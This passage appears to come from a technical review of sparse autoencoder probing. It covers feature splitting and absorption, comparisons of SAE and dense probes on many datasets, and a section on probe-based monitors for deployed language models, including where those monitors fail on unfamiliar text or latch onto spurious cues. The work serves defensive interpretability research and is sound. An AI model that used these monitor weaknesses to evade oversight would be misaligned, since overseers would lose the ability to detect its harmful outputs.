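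The two SAEs are tied at k = 1 on sae-probes, and the wider one is 0.6 points behind at k = 5. Whatever lowers the wider SAE's score on the original test therefore has almost no effect on its average over the 113 sae-probes datasets.

The two SAEs may also differ in L0 as well as width. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design, where L0 depends on learned thresholds, and offers several SAEs for each width. At layer 12, those with 65,000 latents have L0 values of 21, 38, 72, 141 and 297, according to the file names in Google's public repository, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*. Chanin used the "canonical" SAE of each width, which Google defines as the one with an average L0 closest to 100, so the wider SAE would have an L0 of 72.

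Chanin measured an L0 of 124.7 for the narrower SAE, which would mean it has about 70% more active latents per token than the wider one. But Google's label and Chanin's measurement may not be comparable, because L0 depends on the text used to measure it and on whether special tokens count.

So we can't attribute the 3.4-point gap to width alone. The narrower SAE's higher L0 may have helped it, although the size and even the direction of this effect are uncertain at these values. A better comparison would match the two SAEs' L0. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which introduces a new type of dictionary, does this by pairing each baseline Gemma Scope SAE with the new dictionary closest to it in L0. It also compares the new dictionaries with SAEBench checkpoints trained on about the same number of tokens.

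In the SAEBench suite, where dictionaries of different widths had the same L0 targets, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores differed little between widths. The evidence suggests that at layer 12, greater width lowers scores slightly or not at all.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

There are two common explanations for why a wider dictionary might do worse on this test. In both, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without having one latent that covers a whole concept.

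The first is feature splitting, as with the separate latents for French text about farming and French text about trade. A wider dictionary has more room for such narrow latents.

The other is feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept still exists but fails to activate on some examples of it. Karvonen and colleagues use the example of words that start with S. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears. But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent at zero. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so training for sparsity favors it. Someone inspecting the "starts with S" latent would find that it responds to most such words but misses a seemingly arbitrary few.

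The effect on accuracy is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that half the examples are positive and that the latents are never active on negatives. If the chosen latents cover a share $r$ of the positives, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{r}{2}$$

because the probe gets all the negatives right and misses only the positives that no chosen latent covers.

| What the probe uses | Positives covered | Accuracy |
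|---|---|---|
| One latent for the whole concept | 100% | 100% |
| One latent with 5% of cases absorbed | 95% | 97.5% |
| One of five equal fragments | 20% | 60% |
| Two of the five fragments | 40% | 70% |
| All five fragments | 100% | 100% |

Splitting can therefore lower the score a lot at k = 1 and not at all at k = 5. If the concept had ten equal fragments, the score would be 55% at k = 1 and only 75% at k = 5. Absorption lowers the score much less, because the general latent still covers most cases. A larger k may not recover the missing cases, since they can be spread over many specific latents that each cover only a few.

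The formula also helps interpret the real scores. If all errors were missed positives, the accuracy of 75.6% for the narrower Gemma SAE would mean that its best latents covered 51% of positives on average, and the 72.2% for the wider one would mean 44%. Even a gap of 3.4 points would therefore require a considerable loss of coverage, about 7% of all positives. These figures are not estimates of actual coverage, because real latents are also active on some negative texts.

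### How well these causes explain the scores

The evidence for splitting comes partly from how the scores change with k. Between k = 1 and k = 5, the wider Gemma SAE gains 13.0 points on SAEBench sparse probing and the narrower one gains 11.5. Splitting would shrink the gap between their scores in this way, but so would both scores approaching the same ceiling.

Most architectures got worse with width on tests of how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting explains this, citing earlier work in which wider SAEs divided features more finely. Their hypothesis is mainly about other tests in their suite, and they did not check whether the latents chosen in the probing tasks were fragments of the labelled concepts.

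The absorption test in their suite includes a procedure that could be used for this. They run k-sparse probing on a spelling task (which letter a word starts with) and add one latent at a time. If a new latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as another fragment of the concept. Applying the same rule to the probing datasets would show how many fragments each concept has at each width, although a latent could also meet the threshold by covering one part of a compound label.

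The evidence that absorption increases with width is better. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries for every architecture, though the increase was slight for Matryoshka. But they measured it only on latents for first letters, while the probing tasks are about languages, professions, products and topics. Their result doesn't establish that latents for these concepts fail to activate as often when the concept is present.

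Matryoshka dictionaries come closest to testing the cause experimentally, because they are designed to counter absorption. In one of Chanin's dictionaries, the nested parts were the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. If the latent for "short" is outside the first 2,048, those latents still have to reconstruct the word's activation without it. The "starts with S" latent then has to be active, or their reconstruction will lack the "starts with S" direction.

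*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a toy model with general "parent" features and specific "child" features that occur only with their parents. In a standard SAE, the parent's latent switched off when one of its children was active, which is an example of absorption. Matryoshka training avoided this. This result and the good Matryoshka scores in SAEBench make it plausible that less absorption leads to better probing. But the nested training also changes the dictionary in other ways, and the lead on probing was small.

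Absorption explains other results less well. ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption in the suite, yet those with an L0 above 200 had the best scores at k = 1. A higher L0 reduces absorption, which may account for some of this. Still, if absorption were the main influence on the score, the architecture most prone to it should not have scored highest.

The effect of absorption also depends on how a test reduces a text to one set of latents. The loss of 2.5 points in the table applies when each example is a single token. SAEBench sparse probing averages over as many as 128 tokens, so if a French latent fails on 5% of them, its average falls by only about 5%, and the probe should still classify the text correctly. Absorption should do more damage on sae-probes, which uses only the last token. But the two Gemma SAEs are tied on sae-probes at k = 1, so absorption is unlikely to explain their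 gap on SAEBench.

Splitting can still affect scores after averaging if the split latents divide text by topic, such as French about farming and French about trade. The effect mostly disappears if they divide it by word type, because nearly every French text contains verbs, nouns and articles. The tie on sae-probes also counts against splitting as an explanation, unless splitting affects the broad categories of the original test more than the varied labels of the 113 datasets. That is possible, but checking it would require examining the selected latents.

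### Newer dictionaries

Several papers from 2026 use probes to evaluate new kinds of SAE, but not all use the same test. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports "sparse probing" on eight tasks from SAEBench, but its probe is a logistic regression on all the latents, with no limit k. Such a probe can combine any number of fragments of a split feature, so splitting would hardly affect its score. The score measures whether the latents preserve the information and can't be compared with one at k = 1 or k = 5.

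*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses sae-probes with its 113 datasets. It compares SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B after whitening, which makes the activations vary equally in every direction. In one configuration, five SAEs that differed only in their training seed averaged 76.5% accuracy at k = 1 and 81.0% at k = 5, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 points.

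These scores are almost the same as those of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, which scored 76.3% at k = 1 and 80.0% and 80.6% at k = 5, although the new SAEs were trained on transformed activations and on only 50 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope used. Average accuracy at this layer seems to stay near 76% at k = 1 under quite different training conditions, which suggests that much of the score depends on the language model and the tasks rather than the dictionary.

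## Comparison with dense probes and other baselines across many datasets

Quite different dictionaries score near 76% at k = 1 on sae-probes, and judging whether that is good requires a baseline that is not an SAE. Comparing SAEs with a baseline that has the same number of inputs, such as k dimensions of the residual stream, tests whether the dictionary concentrates concepts. Comparing them with a dense probe tests whether an SAE helps someone who wants an accurate classifier. SAEs outperform baselines with the same number of inputs but usually do worse than dense probes.

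### The same number of inputs

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench sparse probing directly on dimensions of the residual stream. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this baseline reached 65% accuracy, presumably at k = 1, and all their SAEs did significantly better. The Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents reached 76.0% at the same layer. If chance accuracy is 50%, the best latent is 26 points above chance and the best residual dimension is 15 points above.

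This is a weak baseline, since there is little reason to expect a single residual dimension to mean anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a stronger one. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on until there are as many directions as dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. The resulting dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly but is not sparse, since nearly all its components are active on every token.

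The SAEs with 65,000 latents beat PCA, and their lead grew substantially from k = 1 to k = 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be particularly good at capturing concepts that need several latents. Some of the lead may also come from the size of the dictionary, because PCA offers 2,304 candidates at this layer and the SAE offers about 28 times as many. A later section covers tests with random dictionaries that are relevant to this explanation.

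The equal-budget results support the claim that SAEs concentrate labelled concepts better than the raw dimensions or the main directions of variation do. They don't show how much of the available information a few latents capture. A dense probe on layer 10 of another model, Pythia-1B, reached 94% on the SAEBench tasks. If a dense probe does about as well on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scores about 18 points lower than it at k = 1 (76.0%) and about 6 points lower at k = 5 (87.8%).

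### Why an SAE might beat a dense probe

A dense probe that uses a single latent's encoder weights can reproduce that latent almost exactly. With plenty of labelled data, a dense probe should therefore do at least about as well as any one-latent probe. But on Gemma-2-9B it has to fit about 3,500 weights, and with few or unreliable labels it may fit chance patterns in the training texts. An SAE probe with 16 latents has far fewer weights to fit. If the latents already match meaningful concepts, having fewer weights could help more than the lost information hurts.

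Kantamneni and colleagues set out to test this idea on their 113 datasets. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They compared SAE probes with five methods that read the residual stream directly:

- logistic regression, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights
- PCA followed by logistic regression on up to 100 components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the training texts with the most similar activations
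- XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

Each method had ten possible settings. The baselines used five methods, while SAE probes always used logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Plain logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other, so the comparison is less lopsided than it looks.

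To choose the SAEs, the researchers tried every Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 with many values of k. A higher L0 and a larger k both improved the average AUC, while width hardly mattered. They therefore used the dictionary with the highest L0 at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), with k = 16 and k = 128. They acknowledge that this choice relied on test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs; the choice of layer, however, favours the baselines.

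The rule for selecting latents may have lowered the performance of the probes with k = 16. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) credits the study with finding that a normalized version of mean-difference selection works better below k = 32. The plain version was good enough for larger k.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the available methods, rather than counting the datasets on which an SAE probe gets the highest test score. They call this test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

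For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUC, which comes from training data held back during fitting, and then measures its AUC on the test set. The researchers did this once with the baselines $B$ alone and once with the SAE probes $S$ added:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^{*}_{B\cup S}\big)-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^{*}_{B}\big)$$

Here $p^{*}$ is the method with the best validation score in each set. If no SAE probe has the best validation score, $\Delta$ is zero. If one does but performs worse on the test set than the baseline it replaced, $\Delta$ is negative.

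Counting wins can make a useless method look useful. Suppose an SAE probe and a dense probe are equally good on all 113 datasets, but their measured AUCs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The SAE probe will win on about half the datasets. Someone who takes the better test score each time will also see an average gain of about 0.011 over the dense probe alone, purely by chance. The quiver test avoids this error because it requires choosing the probe before looking at the test scores. It also accounts for the size of wins and losses, which a count ignores.

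Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the test is biased, because adding several SAE probes to the quiver at once gives more chances for one of them to get a high validation score by luck. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still had a lower average.

### Results in five conditions

The quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data. Noisy labels and shifted texts violate this requirement, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those two conditions.

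| Condition | Design | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95%, the same in training and testing | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any share |
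| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels from 0% to 50%, clean test labels | Logistic regression against an SAE probe with width 16,000 and k = 128 | No average advantage at any share |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, 300 test examples each | Logistic regression against a probe on an SAE with width 131,000 | Often worse |

The researchers had expected SAE probes to lose to dense probes in standard conditions, where a dense probe has enough data. They intended the other four conditions to show the benefit of a small set of meaningful inputs. SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets in some settings, but choosing them on that basis did not raise the average test score.

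Validation scores barely distinguish between methods at the smallest training sizes. With two or three examples, the researchers had to choose settings by performance on the training examples, which most methods separated perfectly. The researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At these sizes, the quiver test therefore comes close to directly comparing an SAE probe with a baseline, and the SAE probes still brought no gain.

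Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results on Llama-3.1-8B, using layer 16 and a TopK SAE from the public Llama Scope collection with a width of 128,000 and an L0 of 55. With standard, scarce, imbalanced or noisy data, SAE probes did not improve on the baselines, although their advantage on a few datasets was larger than on any dataset with Gemma. They did not repeat the covariate shift experiments on Llama.

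Those experiments are the most informative about individual latents. In three of the eight datasets, the test texts were in a different language from the training texts. Three others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or changed the form of the figures' names, and the last two used harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. For the dataset on whether a sentence contains "living room", one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. Translations into 15 languages showed that the latent was most active on English and inactive on French. It responded to an English phrase instead of the idea of a living room, which a test on English text alone could not reveal.

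The researchers also checked whether the probes failed because they used irrelevant latents. For three datasets, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference, then had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Reducing the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for an entailment task, but made the probe worse at recognising politicians. These gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted text, so most of the failure seems to come from the latents themselves. The descriptions also didn't reliably indicate which latents would perform best. The latent ranked last for "living room", described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the best AUC of the eight on French text.

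### Spurious features and bad labels

A person can look up what each latent in an SAE probe responds to, an advantage that AUC does not measure. Kantamneni and colleagues examined their datasets this way.

One dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the dataset: the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran the ordinary dense probe, a logistic regression, over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, so the dense probe led to the same discovery.

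The inspection also revealed a problem with k-sparse probing itself. One latent had AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991 on three datasets about news topics and 1.000 on a dataset about whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying all four by length. A latent that tracks length can therefore score almost perfectly on three of the 113 datasets that are supposed to test for a news topic. Another latent recognised questions about causes with an AUC of 0.947, apparently because it responded to questions that begin with "Why". A high score at k = 1 shows that a latent separates two sets of texts, but researchers have to inspect the latent to tell whether it does so by the labelled concept.

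The other main case was CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in the SAE with 1 million latents had an AUC of 0.76 and appeared to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of its apparent errors looked like labeling errors. For instance, it was highly active on "An example of these substances be tobacco", which is labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In CoLA's original validation, the majority of human judges had disagreed with 13%.

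Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the dataset, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. This apparent advantage for SAEs is weak evidence that the latent was the better judge of grammar. Agreeing with the vote on these sentences means disagreeing with the original label, so a probe that learned the original labels well will score badly. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly.

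Kantamneni and Engels still see some practical value here. In a post accompanying the paper, they write that existing tools for looking up latents made these problems considerably easier to find. They also expect the dense method to fail when the spurious feature is only the second or third most important one, because a dense probe gives a single combined score, whereas an SAE probe lists its latents separately. No controlled experiment has tested either claim, but one would be easy to design, for example by giving two groups of researchers the same flawed datasets and a time limit.

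### Probes on several tokens

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the baseline took the maximum of each residual stream dimension in the same way. This is a poor baseline, because a large value in a single dimension has no particular meaning.

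Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the idea on a random sample of their datasets with k = 128. They also built a better baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read as well as what to read from them:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t} a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_{s}e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token $t$ gets, and $v$ measures the concept in that token's activation $x_t$. Training adjusts both vectors.

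SAE probes on the last token beat the dense last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised the share to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines included the attention probe and each side used whichever of its last-token and multi-token methods scored better on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets but list scores for 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

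Averaging the listed scores, with an SAE whose L0 is 408, gives a better idea of the size of the differences.

| Probe | Average AUC on the 46 datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.934 |
| SAE probe, last token | 0.919 |
| SAE probe, maximum over tokens | 0.924 |
| Attention probe | 0.940 |

The SAE probe on the last token loses to logistic regression on nearly every dataset, but its average AUC is only 0.015 lower, partly because many datasets are so easy that all the probes have an AUC close to 1. With 128 latents, the SAE keeps most of the information that a linear probe can use. This result is weak evidence about k = 1 or k = 5, where the gap is probably much larger.

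On hate speech, the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from reading all the tokens, which did not require an SAE. Logistic regression on the last token had an AUC of 0.722, the SAE probe with the maximum over tokens had 0.788, and the attention probe, which also reads all the tokens, had 0.812. On a dataset about diseases of the digestive system, the SAE probe stayed ahead, with 0.686 against 0.655 for the attention probe and 0.618 for logistic regression.

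A similar dispute concerns a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, who reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Their SAE probes used every latent instead of a selected few, combined several tokens, and converted each latent to 1 or 0 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. Their baselines used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried thresholding in their own multi-token experiment and found it made the SAE probes worse.

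Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare the two studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 papers. They agree that how the baseline is built matters, since Kantamneni and colleagues showed its effect within a single study. But they warn against attributing the whole disagreement to the baseline, because the studies also differ in models, data, selection of latents and classifiers. Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies one and keeps the others the same.

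### From a favourable result to a negative one

In an earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels had reported the project as a success and called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They had tested just over 60 datasets, mostly with probes on the 100 latents with the largest mean difference in a single SAE of 1 million latents. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher levels of noise.

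For each dataset in the scarce-data experiment, the post compared SAE probes with whichever of five baselines had the best test score, a choice the two researchers themselves called cheating in the baselines' favour. The problem was how they interpreted the wins, because an SAE probe that wins 27% of the time helps a practitioner only if the practitioner can recognise those cases in advance. The researchers had also noticed that SAE probes both won most often and lost by the widest margins at small training sizes. A count of wins does not show how large those losses were.

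For the paper, the researchers almost doubled the number of datasets and judged SAE probes by the average effect of adding them to the quiver. In the later post, Subhash and Josh explain that once they chose methods by validation score, they could not reliably tell whether the baseline or the SAE probe would do better on the noisy datasets. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck. Some luck is expected at high noise levels, because labels carry no information when half are flipped at random.

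The conclusions of the case studies changed for a different reason. The SAE results were correct, but nobody had yet tried hard enough to get them without an SAE. Neel Nanda, the senior author, suggested running the logistic regression probe over general text as a sanity check, and to the researchers' surprise it found the same spurious features. The attention probe then removed much of the SAE probes' gain on several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues presented the version with the negative conclusion at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

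### One layer for every task

The study used the same layer for all 113 datasets, which may have hurt sparse probes more than dense ones. A dense probe works at any layer where some weighted sum of the activations reveals the concept, but a sparse probe also needs the SAE at that layer to have one or a few latents for it. For example, a language model may represent a phrase such as "living room" most clearly at an early layer and the topic of a document at a later one. A dense probe at layer 20 could still detect traces of the phrase, while the SAE's latents there may represent other things.

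This concern is more serious because the researchers compared layers using only the baselines. A fair test would select the layer for each kind of probe by validation score, separately for each dataset. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer, so the test is feasible, but none of the studies discussed here ran it. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 of the same model for their spam experiments and list the single layer as a limitation, because the best layer for a concept is not known beforehand. They do not argue that this limitation affects SAE probes more than other probes.

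Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer does not have a large effect. The result also held at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE scores rise at later layers, so SAEs are unlikely to do unusually badly at layer 20. But both findings are averages over many tasks, so they don't fully answer the objection that different tasks have different best layers. Choosing the best layer for each task would also help dense probes, so it might narrow the gap without closing it.

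### Known and unknown concepts

Every dataset in the study has labels, and anyone with labels can train a dense probe. SAEs may be better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this distinction, citing a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues. They hold that SAE probes should be judged against supervised probes when the target is known, but that a reusable set of features can still help with exploration beyond a predefined task.

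This reply limits what the negative result means, but it is not evidence that SAEs are good at discovery. The case studies come closest to providing such evidence, since the researchers had no label for "ends in a full stop" when they found it. They found it faster with an SAE, then found it again without one. K-sparse probing can't show whether SAEs are good at discovery, because it always starts from a labelled concept.

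### Ranking SAEs by a test that they lose

The k-sparse score can still be useful for comparing SAEs when a dense probe scores higher. All SAEs trained on the same layer are compared with the same dense probe, so subtracting its score from each of theirs leaves their ranking unchanged.

SAEs also fall short of supervised probes on artificial data with known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAEs. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how well SAEs learn features, which is what a comparison between dictionaries should measure. On real data, labels that match no natural feature, the limitation Gao and colleagues pointed out, could also contribute.

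K-sparse probing is useful for ranking SAEs only if better dictionaries get visibly better scores. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released over two years, using 16,000-latent dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At k = 16, the newer designs had slightly higher average AUCs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Shaped SAEs* reports a similar contrast between the two SAEBench tests. Its new dictionaries outperformed the available SAE baselines on SAEBench sparse probing at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. The paper presents this as consistent with the finding that SAE features offer little advantage on those datasets. However, that finding came from comparing SAEs with dense probes, whereas this result compares SAEs with other SAEs. The marginal improvement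 could mean that the new dictionaries are better only for the broad categories of the original test, or that scores on the 113 datasets barely depend on differences between SAEs.

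## Sparse and dense probes in monitoring tasks and on unfamiliar data

Most of the scores on the 113 datasets come from test texts that resemble the training texts. A monitor is a classifier that checks a deployed language model for something like harmful requests or personal data. It has to handle text unlike its training data, because users write things that its designers never collected. SAE probes would still be worth using if they did worse than dense probes on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text.

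In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain why they expected sparse probes to transfer better than dense ones to unfamiliar text. They divide the patterns a probe learns into noise, which fails on any new text; accidental cues, which predict the label throughout the original dataset but not elsewhere; and true signal. Enough training data removes the noise, so transfer depends on whether the probe relies more on signal than on accidental cues. A dense probe can pick up many faint cues, while a probe with only a few concept-like latents should have room for just the most important patterns.

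A k-sparse probe can fail on new data if it selects the wrong latent. Suppose one latent is active on 90% of harmful prompts, and another, which responds to formatting, is active on 95% of them because of how the dataset was compiled. Neither is active on harmless prompts, and both have the value 1 when active. Mean-difference selection at k = 1 picks the formatting latent. If half of the new prompts in each class have that formatting, the latent no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

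| Probe | AUC on the new prompts |
|---|---|
| Formatting latent only | 0.50 |
| Both latents, equal weights | 0.84 |
| Intent latent only | 0.95 |

A one-latent probe can therefore transfer better or much worse than a dense probe. The result depends on which latent the selection step picks, and that step uses only the training data, where the accidental cue looks slightly better.

### Detecting harmful intent

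Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect whether the user intended harm, regardless of whether the model complied. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 from other datasets to test transfer. The transfer prompts included harmful prompts that look harmless and vice versa.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. The researchers then tried values of k from 2 to 50. From about k = 5, most of the gap on familiar prompts disappeared, and at about k = 20 the probe fitted the training set. But these probes lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the dense probe, which is the opposite of the prediction. Choosing latents with an L1 penalty instead of by mean difference gave similar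 results.

The team suspected that its SAEs were the problem. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training SAEs on conversations from scratch worked about as well.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which removes the limit on k. With the original SAEs, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. So part of the failure comes from the SAE losing information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts, not from sparse selection.

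This experiment had little chance of favouring SAEs, because the dense probe's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. The researchers had also used SAE latents to help clean the data beforehand. One of the best latents in an early version responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such cues also helped the dense probe, and it eliminated some of the cues that sparse probes were supposed to resist. The team acknowledges that this understates the usefulness of SAEs.

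Other dense probes for harm have transferred less well. In an independent set, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found across 15 models that, when the dataset changed, linear probes did about as well as classifiers that used only sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. DeepMind's near-perfect score probably reflects its test set as much as the performance of dense probes in general.

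### Recognising answerable questions

A harder test of transfer uses a concept that takes different forms in different datasets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) chose answerability, meaning whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tested the probes on four other datasets: IDK, which resembles SQuAD; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; equations, some with an undefined variable; and questions about the age of a celebrity or an invented person.

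The SAEs were Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents, on layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. The probes were applied at the last token. The main results use each latent's value before the JumpReLU step, as probe loss does. At layer 31, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for the dense probe.

Outside SQuAD, neither kind of probe was consistently better. Both did well on equations. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on IDK, and a few did fairly well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. The dense probe's accuracy on the other datasets also varied strongly when Heindrich and colleagues trained it on ten different samples of SQuAD.

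The good results for individual latents call for some caution, because the charts show several top latents for each dataset and one that transferred well is easy to spot afterwards. A practitioner would have to pick that latent in advance using SQuAD alone. At layer 31, the three best latents on SQuAD happened to transfer better than the others, but in further tests this pattern did not hold beyond the top latent.

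Larger groups of latents did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did not beat the best single latent, and some did worse. Trying every group of five is impossible, so the researchers built groups step by step, combining the 50 best groups of one size with the 500 best single latents.

### Pooled latents

The most encouraging early result came from Anthropic's October 2024 study of prompts about biological weapons, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic harmful and harmless prompts. The SAE classifier used every latent's maximum over the prompt, with an L1 penalty. On a test set translated into several languages and text encodings, it had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the untranslated version of the same data.

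Raw activations, however, performed slightly better on the dataset labelled "human". This is arguably the more important test, since the other datasets were synthetic, like the training data. The researchers had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset except the human one. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting.

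SAE latents also helped Bricken and colleagues find an accidental cue. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, and the SAE classifier used it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The classifier on raw activations was just as sensitive to the cue.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI repeated much of this setup on a larger scale in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents, of which 64 were active per token on average. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest mean difference. The score depended little on how many they kept, and for harassment, with the most training data, even 10 latents were competitive.

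The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes on pooled latents generally beat a dense probe on the last token, except on sentiment when training data were scarce. In that case, SAE probes did better when they also read only the last token, probably because the model had already gathered the sentiment there and the other tokens added noise. Taking the maximum of raw activations made dense probes worse.

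Tillman and Mossing tested transfer from English passages to other languages, and between single messages and longer conversations. They ran both tests for harassment and for violence, making four cases. In two of them, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar passages than dense probes with the same score on familiar ones. This is a fair way to measure robustness, but it doesn't show that SAE probes had lower final scores for a given amount of training data. The test set was also fairly small, with 522 passages before the split by language or format.

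Dense probes transferred better when the researchers followed each passage with a question asking the model whether it contained, for example, violence, and then probed the last token. This prompted probe matched or beat the ordinary dense probe in all four cases, but it requires an additional run of the model, which SAE probes don't need.

Later researchers reached different conclusions about the Anthropic result. Tillman and Mossing replicated the benefit of pooling latents, while Smith and colleagues found only a small one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that attention probes, which Tillman and Mossing did not include, removed much of the advantage. The gain on translated text has not proved general either, since the OpenAI SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages. However, Anthropic translated existing prompts, while OpenAI used passages originally written in other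 languages, and only Anthropic had added task-related text to the SAE's training data.

### Cases where SAE probes did better

The strongest practical case comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire built a detector of personal data, such as names and addresses, for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The training data were synthetic for privacy reasons, but the detector had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. The SAE had 32,768 latents and took its input from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. On the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than attention probes or probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

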